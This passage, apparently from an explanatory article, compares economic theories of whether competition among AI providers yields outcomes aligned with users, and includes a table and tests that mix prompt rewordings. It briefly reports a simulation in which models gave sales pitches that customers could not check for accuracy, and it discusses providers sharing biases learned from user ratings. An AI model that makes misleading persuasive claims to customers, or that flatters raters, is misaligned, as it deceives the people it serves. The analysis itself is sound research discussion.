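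The researchers also tested whether suitable mixtures exist. They wrote a prompt that gave a language model certain moral views, made up to 100 rewordings of it, and had the model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each one. A mixture of the rewordings matched the original much better than the best single rewording did. They found the same with film ratings, and with opinion polls in which real people's answers took the place of the prompt. These tests show that a good mixture often exists, which is the theory's main assumption, but the researchers needed the user's own answers to find it. In separate simulations of the version with a trial period, the user did at least as well as the theory predicts.

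The two theories don't contradict each other, because they describe different markets.

| | Ely and Szentes | Collina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | Which machines are common | What each provider's model tells the user |
| Who makes new copies | The machines | Nobody, since the set of providers is fixed |
| What buyers know | A slightly inaccurate reading of each machine's output | How each model will converse, or how well it serves them |
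| What the result requires | Small copying errors that people can't correct | A mixture of the providers' aims close to the user's |
| Outcome | Only machines that make machines are stable | The user does nearly as well as with an aligned model |

El and Zou's simulated customers lacked the knowledge that Collina and colleagues give their user. They saw two sales pitches and could not find out which described the product accurately. A rival could in principle have exposed a false claim, but both pitches came from the same model and praised the same product, so no one had a reason to.

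Competition may also fail to correct a bias that all the providers share. If both drug companies would rather see a doctor prescribe any drug than none, every mixture of their aims contains that preference, and perhaps neither has a reason to mention that the patient would recover with rest. Rival AI companies could come to share a bias if they all train their models on users' ratings and each other's answers, and copy each other's methods. Adding more providers brings the mixture closer to the user's aims only if the new ones have different biases.
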